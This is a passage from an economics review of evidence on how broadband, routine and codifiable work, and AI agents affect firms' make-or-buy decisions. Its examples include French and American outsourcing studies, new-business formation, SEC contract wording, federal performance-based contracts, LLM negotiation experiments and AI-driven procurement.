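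Broadband can therefore increase outsourcing in two ways. It can make contractors cheaper to deal with, which raises λ. Or it can make the firm more productive, so that the firm grows, its in-house wages rise and contractors become the cheaper way to expand. The second would happen even if broadband didn't help the firm communicate with contractors. Bergeaud and colleagues found that connected firms did become more productive, and that broadband raised wages by about 3% on average.

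In the event study, outsourcing rose when broadband arrived but not in similar towns still waiting for it, so a permanent wage gap cannot be the whole explanation. The study cannot separate the two effects of broadband, however. Growth and wages seem the more likely cause of the increase in cleaning and security contracts, since a fast connection may simplify scheduling and billing but does little to help someone clean an office or guard a door. Lower wages are an unlikely motive for outsourcing IT specialists when contractors pay them more. Bergeaud and colleagues suggest that a contractor with many clients can keep its specialists busy and spread its fixed costs, which is close to Stigler's argument.

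Wage savings fit the American results less well. In Forman and McElheran's study, the people who make the castings keep the same employer whoever buys them. Lower wages at the outside pump maker could partly explain the shift, but not why it followed external rather than internal use of the internet. Fort did find that plants in high-wage states were more likely to buy production steps. A plant in Washington was 4.8 percentage points more likely to do so than a similar plant in Mississippi, where production wages were almost 30% lower. This relationship largely disappeared when she compared plants within the same regional economy, while the relationship with networks hardly changed. Wage savings also do not clearly explain why networks matter more where plants use design software. Abramovsky and Griffith's correlation cannot separate the two motives.

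### Cheaper communication and codifiability

A faster internet connection does not make a task easier to write down. In Altindag and colleagues' model, broadband improves the buyer's tools, *τ*, whereas the codifiability argument is about how structured the work is, *s*. Neither the French nor the British study measured *s*, although these studies are often taken as evidence that codifiable work moves out of firms.

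In the French study, an occupation counts as outsourceable if specialist contractors commonly do that kind of work. Cleaning and consulting both qualify, and work in both moved towards contractors. A client can inspect cleaning at the end of a shift, but may be unsure whether a consultant's advice was good even after reading a written report. Bergeaud and colleagues model hard-to-codify tasks as having a low σ, but they did not measure σ for any occupation.

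Forman and McElheran's external index comes somewhat closer, because a plant can share its order status or production schedule over a network only if somebody has recorded it in a standard form. They add in their 2013 draft that such records can make more of a transaction contractible. If both sides can see when goods left the factory, the contract can specify the shipping date, and a supplier that ships late can no longer blame the haulage company. But the index mostly counts information about the order, such as stocks, schedules and delivery. A foundry can report all of this exactly while the skill of making a sound casting remains tacit. The study also cannot show whether plants recorded more than before or only sent existing records more cheaply.

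Of the four studies, only Fort's measures codifiability separately, and it supports a narrower conclusion. Networks had a larger effect where designs were easier to put into a file, so easier communication and codifiability seem to reinforce each other. Her regression cannot show the effect of codifiability alone, because it gives each industry its own starting level, which absorbs any direct effect of design software. The software is also more common in industries with complicated products, where firms may have other reasons to use specialists.

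The kind of codifiability matters. In a simple comparison of industries, Fort found that plants bought more production steps in industries that used more design software, but fewer in industries where work was more routine, meaning that it required less creative thinking. Designing a part may take a good deal of creativity, but the finished design can still be sent to an outside supplier as a file.

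## Evidence from routine work: sourcing abroad and new local suppliers

Comparing industries, Fort found that American plants bought fewer production steps where work was more routine. In an earlier study of trade data, *Adaptation and the Boundary of Multinational Firms*, Costinot, Oldenski and Rauch (2011) found that American imports were more likely to come from an independent supplier when the industry's work was more routine. These results don't necessarily conflict, because they concern different decisions. Fort asked whether plants bought production steps at all, and most of those purchases were from domestic suppliers. Costinot and colleagues asked whether the buyer and seller of imported goods belonged to the same company.

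### Which imports come from inside the firm

Their explanation is close to Bajari and Tadelis's account of contracts that are expensive to change. A task goes as planned with probability μ, which Costinot and colleagues call its routineness. Otherwise a problem comes up that the contract did not foresee, and somebody has to fix it. The labour that a task takes is therefore

**planned labour + (1 − μ) × labour needed to fix a problem**

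Costinot and colleagues assume that an independent supplier needs less planned labour than a subsidiary, but more labour to fix a problem. Suppose a supplier plans on 10 hours and needs 8 more to fix a problem, while the subsidiary plans on 12 and needs 3 more. The supplier then takes fewer hours on average as long as problems come up less than 40% of the time. Fixing problems with an outsider could take longer because the two sides have to renegotiate, because the supplier cuts corners, or because they lack the shared vocabulary that colleagues develop. The paper does not try to settle which reason matters most.

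Costinot and colleagues use data from a customs form on which importers state whether they are related to the seller, meaning that one of them owns at least 6% of the other. Related parties accounted for 47% of American imports by value in 2006, ranging from 4% for footwear to 92% for motor vehicles. To measure routineness, they took O*NET's rating of how important it is in each occupation to make decisions and solve problems, reversed the scale, and averaged it over the occupations that each industry employs in the United States. Of the 77 manufacturing industries, meat products ranked as the most routine and computer equipment as the least.

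They first compared every pair of industries for each of 55 exporting countries in 2006. In 57% of about 141,000 comparisons, the less routine industry had the larger share of trade within firms, compared with 50% expected by chance. The figure was 67% for imports from China but only 38% for imports from Cambodia. Motor vehicles are a conspicuous exception. They rank among the more routine industries but have the largest share of trade within firms.

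Regressions for 2000 to 2006 then controlled for other industry characteristics, such as capital, skills and R&D. In the most cautious regression, an industry that was one standard deviation less routine had a within-firm share that was 0.08 standard deviations higher, or about 2% of the value of imports. The estimate was more than twice as large without these controls, so much of the raw relationship arises because less routine industries also do more research and employ more skilled people. R&D predicted trade within firms more strongly than routineness did. The property-rights theory can explain that result, but so can firms' desire to protect trade secrets.

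The occupation data describe American factories, but the imports are made in foreign ones. If a computer company designs its machines in California and imports them assembled, the routineness score reflects the work of its engineers rather than the assembly work done abroad. Consistent with this mismatch, the estimate was larger for imports from rich countries, whose factories probably resemble American ones more closely.

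Related-party imports also include sales by foreign parents to their American subsidiaries, as when a Japanese car maker ships cars to its own American distributor. In such cases, no American firm is choosing between making and buying. Costinot and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis for countries where American-owned firms handled at least two thirds of the trade within firms. The relationship had the same direction, but it was mostly significant only at the 10% level when they included the other characteristics. The trade data support a small effect in the direction the theory predicts.

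Oldenski (2011), in *The Task Composition of Offshoring by U.S. Multinationals*, found a much larger effect, but on where firms locate work rather than on who does it. Oldenski used confidential government data on American multinationals in 2004 to measure what each company's foreign affiliates shipped back to the United States as a share of the parent's total sales. The analysis compares affiliates of the same parent, so differences between companies in strategy or finance cannot explain the result. The expected share was 60% lower for an industry at the 75th percentile of problem-solving intensity than for one at the 25th. Less routine industries still had lower shares after Oldenski controlled for how much the work involves talking to customers, another reason to keep a service at home. The relationship was stronger in services than in manufacturing.

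As Oldenski notes, these data cover only work that stays inside the firm. The result shows that routine work moves abroad more easily, but not that it leaves the firm more easily. Altindag and colleagues cite Oldenski, along with Costinot and colleagues, as evidence that routine tasks are easier to buy at arm's length across borders, but Oldenski did not test that.

Neither dataset covers a firm that hands work to another firm nearby, such as a hospital group that hires a coding company across the street. If the group instead moved its coding to an office it owned in Manila, the move could show up in data like Oldenski's.

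### New businesses in places with more routine work

Altindag and colleagues looked for signs of this domestic outsourcing in the number of new businesses. Between 2005 and 2019, applications to start a business in the United States rose by 40%, while the share of applications that led to a firm with employees fell by nearly half. Altindag and colleagues reasoned that established firms might be handing routine office work to small local specialists. If so, the places with the most routine work should have gained the most new businesses.

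The study compared 722 commuting zones, groups of counties that roughly match local labour markets. Its measure of routine work combines repetition and automation. By that measure, 31.4% of workers in the average zone had routine jobs in 2005, with a standard deviation of 3.1 percentage points across zones. The measure mainly picks up office work. Across zones, its correlation is 0.71 with routine-cognitive work and −0.29 with routine-manual work. A business application in these data is a request for a federal tax number, which owners usually make before they hire anyone, and many applicants never hire.

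A simple comparison of zones could mislead, because the 2005 measure contains errors and because whatever gave a place its routine jobs may also have affected its later growth. Altindag and colleagues therefore used a shift-share instrument, which predicts each zone's routine share from the industries it had in 1990. Suppose that half of insurance workers and a tenth of farm workers in the rest of the country had routine jobs that year. A zone with 20% of its workers in insurance and 80% in farming would have a predicted share of

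**0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 10% = 18%**

A zone with only 5% of its workers in insurance would have a predicted share of 12%. The industry figures for the rest of the country exclude the zone's own state, so that local events don't affect them. The estimates use only the part of the 2005 differences that these predictions account for. They also compare zones within the same state and control for unemployment, education, age, immigration and manufacturing employment.

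| Outcome, 2005–2019 | Change for each extra percentage point of routine employment |
|---|---|
| **Business applications per 100,000 residents** | +27.8 |
| **The same, by ordinary least squares (no instrument)** | +15.0 |
| **The same, with a control for industrial robots** | +25.3 |
| **New establishments per 100,000 residents** | +2.87 (significant at 10%) |
| **Share of establishments with 1–4 employees** | +0.197 points |
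| **Share of establishments with 5–19 employees** | −0.111 points |
| **Number of industries present in the zone** | +5.75 |

A zone with a routine share one standard deviation higher gained about 86 more applications per 100,000 residents, a difference of roughly 9%. Most of the difference appeared after 2010. The effect on new establishments, which have employees, was about a tenth as large. The number of new establishments was falling in the average zone, so places with more routine work generally had a smaller fall.

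The main estimate compares places and is a poor guide to the national rise in applications. If each percentage point of routine employment added 27.8 applications per 100,000 residents, the average share of 31.4% would account for a rise of 873, but the actual rise in the average zone was 146.

The estimates also don't measure technological change, because the routine share is fixed at its 2005 level. The French study of broadband could compare towns before and after they were connected, but there was no similar change here that affected only some zones. More outsourcing in places with more routine work could result from better record-keeping and monitoring. It could equally result from firms wanting to pay lower wages through contractors, which the study can't rule out because it has no data on wages.

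The relationship between routine work and applications is robust to many checks. The estimate is 34.2 when the instrument uses industries from 1980, 28.4 with a control for exposure to the Great Recession, and 27.7 with a control for competition from Chinese imports. Leaving out any single state changes it little. The instrument also does not predict later changes in state corporate taxes, minimum wages, right-to-work laws or the enforcement of non-compete agreements, any of which might have affected new businesses.

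The instrumental-variable estimate of 27.8 may exceed the simple estimate of 15.0 for two reasons. Errors in measuring routine work would pull the simple estimate towards zero, and the instrument would correct this. But a place's old industries may also affect business formation in ways unrelated to routine tasks, and the instrumental-variable estimate would then wrongly include those effects.

### Insurance towns and coal towns

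Altindag and colleagues calculated how much each industry contributes to the estimate. Insurance has 16% of the total weight, and the top ten industries together have 54%. The four industries after insurance are crop farming, coal mining, construction and livestock, where routine jobs are relatively rare. Much of the evidence therefore comes from comparing places that had many insurance offices in 1990 with places that had farms, mines and building sites.

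When they rebuilt the instrument without insurance, the estimate fell only to 22.8, but its standard error rose from 6.2 to 12.6, so the estimate was significant only at the 10% level. The estimate stayed between 21.5 and 24.6 as they removed the top six industries one after another. Once they removed seven or more, it fell to between 14 and 20 and was no longer statistically significant.

Altindag and colleagues reply that the loss of precision is unsurprising because they deliberately discarded information. The estimate also never turned negative. When they used the employment shares of the top five or ten industries as separate instruments, the results were again close to 27 or 28. These checks make it unlikely that one unusual industry produced the result. They help less if insurance towns and coal towns diverged after 2005 for reasons unrelated to outsourcing.

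Population growth is one such reason. Altindag and colleagues divide every year's applications by the zone's population in 2000, so a zone's measured rate rises when it gains residents, even if they are no more likely to start businesses than the existing ones. In a version of the analysis that uses logarithms, each extra point of routine employment goes with about 2.9% more applications over the 14 years. If population also grew by about 3% more for each point, that would be enough to produce this result. The controls for education and immigration probably capture part of any such difference, but the analysis does not control for population growth itself.

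Data on business applications start too late to show whether these places were already diverging before 2005. Data on new establishments go back further and show no stable positive relationship with routine work in any of the five-year periods between 1990 and 2005. This is evidence against a long-standing advantage, but it cannot rule out one that began later.

The standard errors may also be too small. Altindag and colleagues calculated them with several methods that allow for similar events in neighbouring zones or in the same state or region. None allows for similar events in distant places with the same industries, such as two insurance centres on opposite coasts.

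### Office work, robots and lost jobs

If local outsourcing explains the new businesses, routine office work should matter more than routine factory work, which firms can automate or move to distant plants. Altindag and colleagues found this pattern. An extra point of routine-cognitive employment went with 43.1 more applications per 100,000 residents, while an extra point of routine-manual employment went with 5.9 fewer, which was not statistically different from zero. The main estimate barely changed when they controlled for industrial robots, using European robot adoption as an instrument. They conclude that factory automation does not explain their result.

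The timing fits less well. Altindag and colleagues interpret the larger effect after 2010 as a gradual response by suppliers. But the effect of routine-cognitive work fell from 26.1 between 2005 and 2010 to 16.9 afterwards, when it was no longer statistically significant, and the estimate for routine-manual work fell from 6.0 to −12.0. Part of the later result may therefore come from weak business formation in places with routine factory jobs rather than more outsourcing of office work.

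Job losses are another possible explanation. Office software can replace routine-cognitive workers as robots replace factory workers, and controlling for robots does not remove this effect. Suppose a hospital's new software replaces a records coder, and she applies for a tax number. Her application looks the same in the data whether she goes on to code records for the hospital as a contractor, which is outsourcing, or opens a flower shop, which is not.

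### What kind of businesses they were

The evidence on size fits the idea of small local suppliers, but it does not separate new firms from old ones. Altindag and colleagues measured the share of all establishments, old and new, in each size class. A shop that cuts its staff from six people to four raises the share of very small establishments, just as a new shop with four people does.

To measure quality, Altindag and colleagues used data from the Startup Cartography Project, which predicts from a company's registration details how likely it is to reach a stock-market listing or a major acquisition. These data cover 680 of the zones and end in 2016. In these data, places with more routine work did not have significantly more startups, whether or not the startups were weighted by quality. The average quality of their startups declined relative to other places. Altindag and colleagues describe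 this decline as statistically indistinguishable from zero, but their table marks it as significant at the 5% level. The estimate is almost two standard errors from zero, so the decline does seem to be significant at that level, but barely. Lower average quality is compatible with their theory, since a payroll office with three employees is useful to its clients even if it never grows. But the same decline would appear if people were starting businesses because they had lost their jobs.

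Altindag and colleagues also expected the range of industries in each zone to widen as specialists took over work that established firms had done for themselves. The estimate of 5.75 extra industries for each point of routine employment is large and precise. But an industry counts as present once it has one establishment, so a zone's first brewery raises the count as much as its first payroll company. Population growth would also tend to bring new industries.

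Their evidence that established firms became narrower is weaker. It relies on secondary production, which is output outside an industry's main line of business. They observed this only for whole industries, nationally, in 2007, and had no data on individual firms. They weighted each industry's 2007 share of secondary production by its local employment in 2005 and in 2019.

The fall in secondary production that Altindag and colleagues found in places with more routine work shows a change in the mix of industries. It does not show whether firms gave up activities. Suppose secondary production makes up 10% of output in one industry and 2% in another. A town with half its workers in each has an average of 6%. If the first industry shrinks to 40% of employment, the average falls to 5.2%, even if every firm still makes what it made before.

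This weakens their case against a general local boom as the explanation. They argue that a boom could bring more industries to a place but would not make established firms narrower. However, a boom in services could lower their measure if service industries have less secondary production than slower-growing industries.

### The wording of contracts

None of these measures shows who the new businesses sold to. To study relations between buyers and suppliers, Altindag and colleagues used contracts that public companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock-market regulator. They searched service, supply and licence agreements for terms about performance and results, such as "deliverable", "statement of work" and "service-level agreement", and for terms about technology, such as "algorithm", "cloud-based" and "data integration".

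They calculated how much the share of contracts with such terms changed in each industry between 2004–2006 and 2017–2019. They then averaged these changes for each zone, weighting them by the zone's employment in each industry in 2005. Zones with more routine work had higher averages for both sets of terms. When they separated the two kinds of routine work, the relationship came from routine-cognitive work.

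This calculation uses no local contracts, so a zone gets a high average if it has many insurance workers and insurers anywhere in the country changed their contracts. Because a zone's routine share also depends on its industries, the result mainly shows that industries with a lot of routine office work changed their contract wording more. The theory predicts this, but the 722 zones add little to a comparison of industries. The filings also cover only contracts that matter to the company as a whole, which would rarely include one with a local supplier that has four employees.

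Changes in lawyers' drafting habits could also explain the pattern, so Altindag and colleagues looked for a similar one in credit agreements. Companies use these to borrow money, not to outsource work, so the theory predicts no effect, and the researchers found no significant relationship. This placebo test is less convincing than it seems because it measures the length of credit agreements, not their terms. If lawyers began to put "cloud-based" into every kind of document, loan contracts would hardly get longer.

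A second comparison covers different contracts filed by the same companies between 2000 and 2019. Business contracts became shorter relative to credit agreements, which Altindag and colleagues take as a sign of simpler relations with suppliers. The reported difference is only 0.012% a year, which would shorten a 10,000-word contract by about 23 words over 19 years.

In the same comparison, however, language about relationship-specific investments became more common in service, supply and licence agreements, relative to credit agreements. It should have become rarer if buyers were moving towards suppliers they could easily replace. Altindag and colleagues report this increase in an appendix but do not discuss it. The increase is small, and it could mean that contracts now do more to protect such investments. But more protection would suggest the long, close relationships that Clemons and colleagues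 predicted more than the arm's-length supply that Altindag and colleagues have in mind.

The number of different partners each company had such contracts with rose by about 1.8% a year, while the number of contracts stayed flat. This is the most direct sign in the filings that companies were spreading work across more outside firms. It contrasts with Bakos and Brynjolfsson's finding that firms were using fewer suppliers. But the increase has no comparison group, and a company's largest contracts may not be typical of the rest.

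### How the federal government buys services

Federal purchases provide evidence from outside the stock market. A performance-based contract specifies the results a contractor must achieve but not the method, much like the short list of measures in Altindag and colleagues' model. They compared 22 categories of service in fiscal years 2007 and 2019 and found that the share of performance-based contracts rose in all of them. They emphasise the large increases in administrative and computing services, which they consider codifiable, and the small ones in construction and architecture, where each project is different.

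| Category | Performance-based, 2007 | Performance-based, 2019 | Fixed-price, 2007 | Fixed-price, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Research and development** | 12.1% | 50.0% | 30.5% | 27.7% |
| **Professional and administrative** | 20.1% | 55.4% | 57.8% | 72.7% |
| **Computing and telecommunications** | 27.9% | 61.1% | 64.1% | 88.7% |
| **Architecture and engineering** | 0.7% | 10.3% | 86.3% | 92.0% |
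| **Construction** | 0.2% | 6.8% | 96.5% | 99.2% |

Research and development does not fit this account. Its performance-based share rose by 37.9 percentage points, the second-largest increase of the 22, even though research results are about as hard to specify in advance as those of any service.

Government rules offer a simpler explanation for the small increases in construction and architecture. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *37.102 Policy* (2026) requires agencies to use performance-based methods as far as practicable, but it exempts construction and architect-engineer services. The same exemptions appear in 2004 instructions attached to *Use of Performance-Based Acquisitions* (Burton, 2006), a memo from the White House's procurement office. Those instructions set a target of 40% of eligible spending, and *Fiscal Year 2008 Performance-Based Acquisition Performance Goal* (Denett,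 2007) later raised the target from 45% to 50%. Agencies were therefore required to write more performance-based contracts from the first year of the comparison, except in construction and architecture.

The targets do not explain the increase in research contracts, because the procurement office excluded research when measuring progress towards them. But the general preference for performance-based methods still applied to research.

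The figures on fixed-price contracts, which Altindag and colleagues print but do not discuss, support the codifiability argument better. In Bajari and Tadelis's model, a fixed price suits work that the buyer can specify well in advance. The fixed-price share rose by 24.6 percentage points in computing and 14.9 in professional and administrative services, but fell by 2.8 in research. One would expect this pattern if office and computing work had become easier to specify and research had not. The share in construction had little room to rise because almost all of that work was already at a fixed price. The regulation favours fixed prices for services in general, which does not by itself explain why the share rose in computing but fell in research. All of these contracts were with outside suppliers, so the figures show how the government bought services, but not whether it stopped providing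 any of them itself.

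## AI agents and the cost of finding, contracting with and checking suppliers

On-board computers and broadband made it cheaper to record work or send information about it, but people still had to find suppliers, agree terms and judge the results. AI agents, software systems that can plan and carry out a series of steps with little supervision, could take over much of this, which would directly reduce the interface cost, G.

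*The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) predicts that AI agents will lower the cost of searching, communicating and contracting. Coase explained the existence of firms by much the same costs, so the chapter predicts "significant shifts" in make-or-buy decisions as these costs fall. This is a conjecture. The chapter has no data on firms and deals mostly with consumers.

### The steps of a coding purchase

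Suppose a hospital that uses outside coding has an interface cost of $120,000 a year, with one-off costs spread over the life of the contract. The table shows what might happen if the hospital used agents wherever they help. The figures are hypothetical and in thousands of dollars.

| Step | Before | With agents | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Finding suppliers** | 10 | 4 | Confirm that the supplier is real and competent |
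| **Writing the specification** | 15 | 8 | Decide the cases that the manual leaves open |
| **Negotiating** | 10 | 3 | Set limits and approve the contract |
| **Connecting record systems** | 25 | 10 | Grant permissions and test the link |
| **Checking the codes** | 40 | 30 | Judge the disputed codes |
| **Answering for errors** | 20 | 20 | All of it |
| **Total** | 120 | 75 | |

Checking the codes and answering for errors rise from half of the interface cost to two thirds of it. Even if the first four steps cost nothing, G would still be $50,000.

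Cheaper search and negotiation favour buying more clearly than cheaper checking does. Cheaper checking, as with other auditing tools, may reduce K as much as G, whereas finding suppliers and negotiating with them have no close equivalent inside the hospital apart from recruiting. But a hospital with a five-year contract searches only once in that time. Agents may therefore matter most for small, frequent purchases, such as a week's backlog of records, where the cost of finding and hiring a supplier used to exceed the gain.

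The saving on search may also shrink once suppliers have agents. Shahidi and colleagues point out that AI-written job applications can flood employers and make it harder to pick the right candidate. A hospital that asks for bids could face the same problem if every coding company can produce a polished proposal at almost no cost. Price differences between sellers mostly persisted after the arrival of the internet, which economists had expected to eliminate them. Sellers may respond to capable agents by making their prices harder to compare.

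Specifying the work is harder, because an agent has to know what the buyer wants. Shahidi and colleagues compare selling a house, where the owner cares mainly about price and speed, with buying one, where dozens of things matter. Similarly, a hospital has less to explain to an agent when it wants simple records coded cheaply by the next morning than when it cares how coders resolve contradictory notes from different surgeons.

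*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a model by Annie Liang in which software representatives can search an unlimited pool of candidates for a match but represent people imperfectly. When enough characteristics matter, a person does better by meeting just two candidates face to face than by using the software. The model is about matching people, but if it carries over to firms, agents will help least with work that is hard to specify, which firms already have reason to keep in-house.

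### Negotiating by machine

Negotiation is the best-measured step. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 simulated negotiations between language models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity and a payment, but only the buyer knew how much demand to expect. The models reached agreement 98.9% of the time and, before any penalty for delay, achieved 95.4% of the largest possible joint gain.

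The AI agents took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the game-theoretic solution. The scoring reduced the gain with each round, so the delay removed 21–34% of the largest possible gain. Liang and Xu treat this penalty as a stress test, not an estimate of the value of time. Two programs can complete three rounds quickly, so a real hospital would probably lose much less.

The weakest models agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for mid-range models and zero for the strongest. The models tested included GPT-5.2, which newer models have since replaced, so buyers can probably avoid such errors easily now if they pay for a good model and check each deal against their costs.

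The choice of model also affected how the buyer and supplier split the gain. When models from the same company negotiated with each other, the buyer received on average 40% of the gain with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. The split depended even more on how patient each agent was told to be. These differences change the supplier's price, p, so one side gains what the other loses. The reduction in G comes from the staff time saved on negotiation.

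Cheaper negotiation could also help after the contract is signed. In the earlier example based on Bajari and Tadelis's model, if agents cut the cost of each change from $10,000 to $2,000, a fixed price would be the better choice for jobs with up to 29 changes, rather than up to five. More complex work could then go to outside suppliers at a fixed price. But Liang and Xu did not test renegotiation, and faster negotiation does not remove the risk of hold-up.

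### Suppliers joined by a common protocol

*The Headless Firm* (Klein and Wieczorek, 2026) focuses on the cost of connecting suppliers. (This is Tassilo Klein, not the Klein of the printing-press example.) If every pair of services needs its own link, 20 services need 190 links, and adding another service means building 20 more. With a shared protocol, each service needs only one link, including any added later. The paper's example is the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI systems to tools and data.

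Once links are cheap, the main question is how fast the cost of checking grows. For a task that involves *k* services, Klein and Wieczorek write this cost as

**b*k*<sup>γ</sup> + d*q**k*²**

The first term is the cost of checking each service's work with standard tests. If γ is below 1, the tests are reusable and this cost rises more slowly than the number of services. The second term is the cost of checking that the services agree with each other, where *q* is the share of services that must agree. The unit costs are *b* and *d*.

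Suppose four services handle a patient's bill by retrieving the notes, proposing codes, applying the insurer's rules and preparing the claim. If b and d are 10 cents and γ is 0.5, checking costs 20 cents when the services are independent and $1.00 when half of them have to agree. With nine services, the figures are 30 cents and $4.35. Medical coding may well be expensive to check, because the procedure, the diagnosis and the claim have to be consistent. Klein and Wieczorek accept that their modular firm fails where tasks depend this closely on one another.

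They predict smaller firms in fields where knowledge changes quickly, such as medicine and law, which extends Bartel and colleagues' argument about machines that soon become obsolete. In fields with stable knowledge, including routine transaction processing, they expect better internal monitoring to favour larger firms. By the codifiability argument, however, routine processing should be among the first work to leave firms.

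The formula alone does not predict firm size, because none of its terms depend on who owns the services. A hospital group could connect 20 of its own departments through the same protocol and save just as much. The protocol reduces the integration part of G, but it can also reduce K, so the prediction about firm size depends on the verbal argument about changing knowledge.

Klein and Wieczorek propose testing whether the cost of adding a supplier stays constant as the network grows, and whether the cost of coordination per task stays roughly stable. They have not carried out either test, and their early evidence is anecdotal. They also founded a company that builds infrastructure for this kind of firm, which is a reason to wait for independent data.

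### Buying the parts of an AI product separately

Many companies sell AI products for a single field, such as accounting or health care. These products usually combine software that does the task with screens, approval steps and records. Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) ask in *Going Headless?* what happens when a customer's general-purpose agent can join such parts together. Some founders and investors advise these companies to go "headless", which means giving up their own screens and letting customers' agents call their services directly.

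Customers could always have bought the parts separately, but making them work together usually cost more than the premium for a complete product. An AI agent reduces this cost. Hydari and Muzaffar think customers can now assemble the parts themselves for tasks that are easy to check, such as data extraction, document classification, health-care coding and finding the relevant standard. Evidence trails, professional sign-off and authoritative records are much harder to assemble from separate parts.

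For a hospital, this lowers G for each part and may lower p if more specialists can compete. The hospital buys in both cases, but the AI company's boundary moves, since it now sells one part and leaves the rest to others. The hospital may even do more itself, because it has to choose the parts and direct the agent that connects them, which the AI company used to do.

This work has a delayed cost, which Hydari and Muzaffar call rule debt. Suppose a manager tells the agent to send any note with two possible diagnoses back to the doctor. The instruction is now hospital policy, but it exists only in a prompt. When an insurer changes its rules, somebody has to find that prompt and every other one on the same question, then test and update them. If nobody keeps a list of these prompts, the hospital will later spend part of the saving in G on finding and fixing them.

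The suppliers of the parts face a new risk of hold-up. An AI company that controls the agent can change which services the agent tries first, or build a competing service itself. An open protocol does not prevent this. In 2023, for example, the software company Wolfram offered its tools through OpenAI's plugin programme, which OpenAI later ended. Parts can also move back inside larger firms. Hydari and Muzaffar cite Rossum, a document-processing company, as a business whose abilities other systems can use, but the software company Coupa acquired it in May 2026.

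Their article applies existing theories to a new market and gives no data on how many buyers have switched from complete products to separate parts.

### Why agents might make firms larger

Zhang and colleagues note that AI can also make in-house work cheaper, so its overall effect on firm boundaries is ambiguous. Hadfield and Koh ask whether agents could remove the limits on a firm's size. People communicate slowly, and most would rather not work, so a large firm spends a lot on sharing information and supervising staff. Agents can exchange information almost instantly, and designers can try to build agents that don't shirk. This would lower the internal governance cost, K.

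Production costs could fall too. Agents generate data as they work, and a firm can use that data to improve all of its agents at once. For example, a correction to one medical coding agent can reach every copy overnight, while a hospital's human coders each have to learn it separately. The firm's production cost, c, may therefore fall as it produces more.

Hadfield and Koh also describe a formal model by Chen, Elliott and Koh (2023), in which firms can merge or split up their capabilities. As it becomes cheaper to hold unrelated capabilities in one organisation, the economy can shift suddenly from many specialised firms to a few large ones. The rest of Hadfield and Koh's argument is conjecture, which they present as a set of open questions.

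The argument about data is a reason to expect larger firms, but not necessarily more in-house work. A medical coding company with 20 hospital clients handles far more records than any one of them. If its contracts let it learn from those records, its agents should improve faster, giving the hospitals more reason to buy from it, and the supplier would be the firm that grows. An AI developer that learns from both hospitals and coding companies could have an even larger advantage.

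Hadfield and Koh give reasons why supervision may not become cheap either. Designers cannot be sure what goal an agent is pursuing, and copies of the same agent tend to make the same mistakes. Shared mistakes also make it harder to check suppliers. If a hospital audits its supplier with the same model that the supplier uses to choose codes, the audit may miss the supplier's errors. The hospital would need a different model or a human auditor, which keeps G up.

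### Fake suppliers and agents that change

In Noahpinion's *Will AI make companies outsource more, or less?*, the economist Noah Smith gives a reason for G to rise. An agent can research every payroll company on the internet, but another agent can invent one, along with its website, customers and reviews. He cites a BBC report about foreign sellers that used AI-generated images and false histories to pose as family-run British businesses. Such fraud could force a buyer to spend heavily on checking suppliers before hiring one.

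His second reason also applies to honest suppliers. A human contractor has much the same skills and character from one month to the next. AI agents have yet to show that they can keep the same goals and abilities over a long business relationship, so a buyer may have to test them repeatedly. Noah Smith compares this with Bitcoin, which uses large amounts of electricity because it has to establish trust again for every transaction. If companies can establish trust more cheaply internally, they will grow.

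This is a conjecture, and the two reasons are not equally strong. Fake suppliers raise the cost of search, which is a small part of G for a hospital with a long contract. The hospital can also call other hospitals or stay with a company it knows, so fraud may protect established suppliers from new ones more than it brings work in-house. Agents whose behaviour changes affect the cost of checking, which is a larger part of G. But a hospital that runs its own coding on a rented model has the same problem when the developer updates the model. Such changes favour in-house work only if the hospital controls when its own agents change and cannot get a supplier to promise the same control.

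The Noahpinion post also predicts many one-person businesses in fields where long-term trust matters less. It cites a working paper by Kim and Koning, which found that new "AI-native" companies have about 25% fewer employees than their peers. That finding measures headcount, not how much the companies buy from others.

### Who answers for the result

Even a correct answer may be of little use to a firm unless someone takes responsibility for it. Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) build a theory on this point in *Redrawing the AI Map*. They agree that agents encourage buyers to use separate suppliers by making it cheaper to combine their services, but they expect this effect to weaken as results become more expensive to verify and responsibility becomes harder to transfer.

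These conditions are separate. A lawyer can verify every citation that an outside service has found and still be responsible for the brief that she files. The theory leads to different predictions for activities that may look like parts of one job:

| Activity | Cost of verifying | Can responsibility be transferred? | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Extracting data from documents** | Low | Yes | Separate component |
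| **Scoring a supplier's risk** | Moderate | Mostly | Separate component |
| **Approving the supplier** | High | No | Stays with the accountable organisation |
| **Signing off an audit** | High | No | Stays with the accountable organisation |

Suppose a hospital has to answer to insurers for every bill, whoever chose the codes. Its contract can make the coding company refund the cost of errors, but the hospital still has to explain a disputed code, so it needs a record of why the coder or agent chose it. This record is harder to keep for agents. An agent can take different steps each time it gets the same request, so the record has to cover the steps as well as the result.

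This adds to G, but the hospital would have to answer for its own employees' codes too, so K already includes a similar cost. Responsibility favours in-house work only to the extent that evidence is harder to obtain from a supplier. Hydari and Muzaffar accept that a firm can use outside computing as long as it controls the evidence, the review and the final decision. For a hospital, that could mean keeping a few expert reviewers and a good set of records in-house, with most of the coding done elsewhere.

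Certification, warranties and insurance can make responsibility easier to transfer, and better testing can make results cheaper to verify. Automated investment advisers became established in the United States under the rules for registered advisers, and regulators issued guidance in 2017 clarifying how those rules applied to them. But after an expensive failure, customers may start to demand more evidence and human review.

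The theory is untested. Hydari and Muzaffar chose their examples to illustrate it and describe them as "not empirical tests".

### What companies were doing in 2026

There is little field evidence on AI agents in procurement, and much of it comes from companies that sell the agents. Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers, according to Liang and Xu. Published descriptions that Hydari and Muzaffar cite suggest that Walmart controls the limits on each negotiation, the rules for referring a case to a person, and the approvals.

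Keelvar's *The Two-Sided Agentic Market in Enterprise Procurement* has the most specific figures. Keelvar runs a purchasing platform, where machines first negotiated with each other in December 2025. By July 2026, suppliers' agents were taking part in more than 1,400 purchasing events a month, concentrated in categories with frequent requests, irregular demand and prices that follow a formula. This pattern fits the idea that agents matter most for small, repeated purchases that are easy to specify. But the count is Keelvar's own, and it doesn't measure how much buyers saved.

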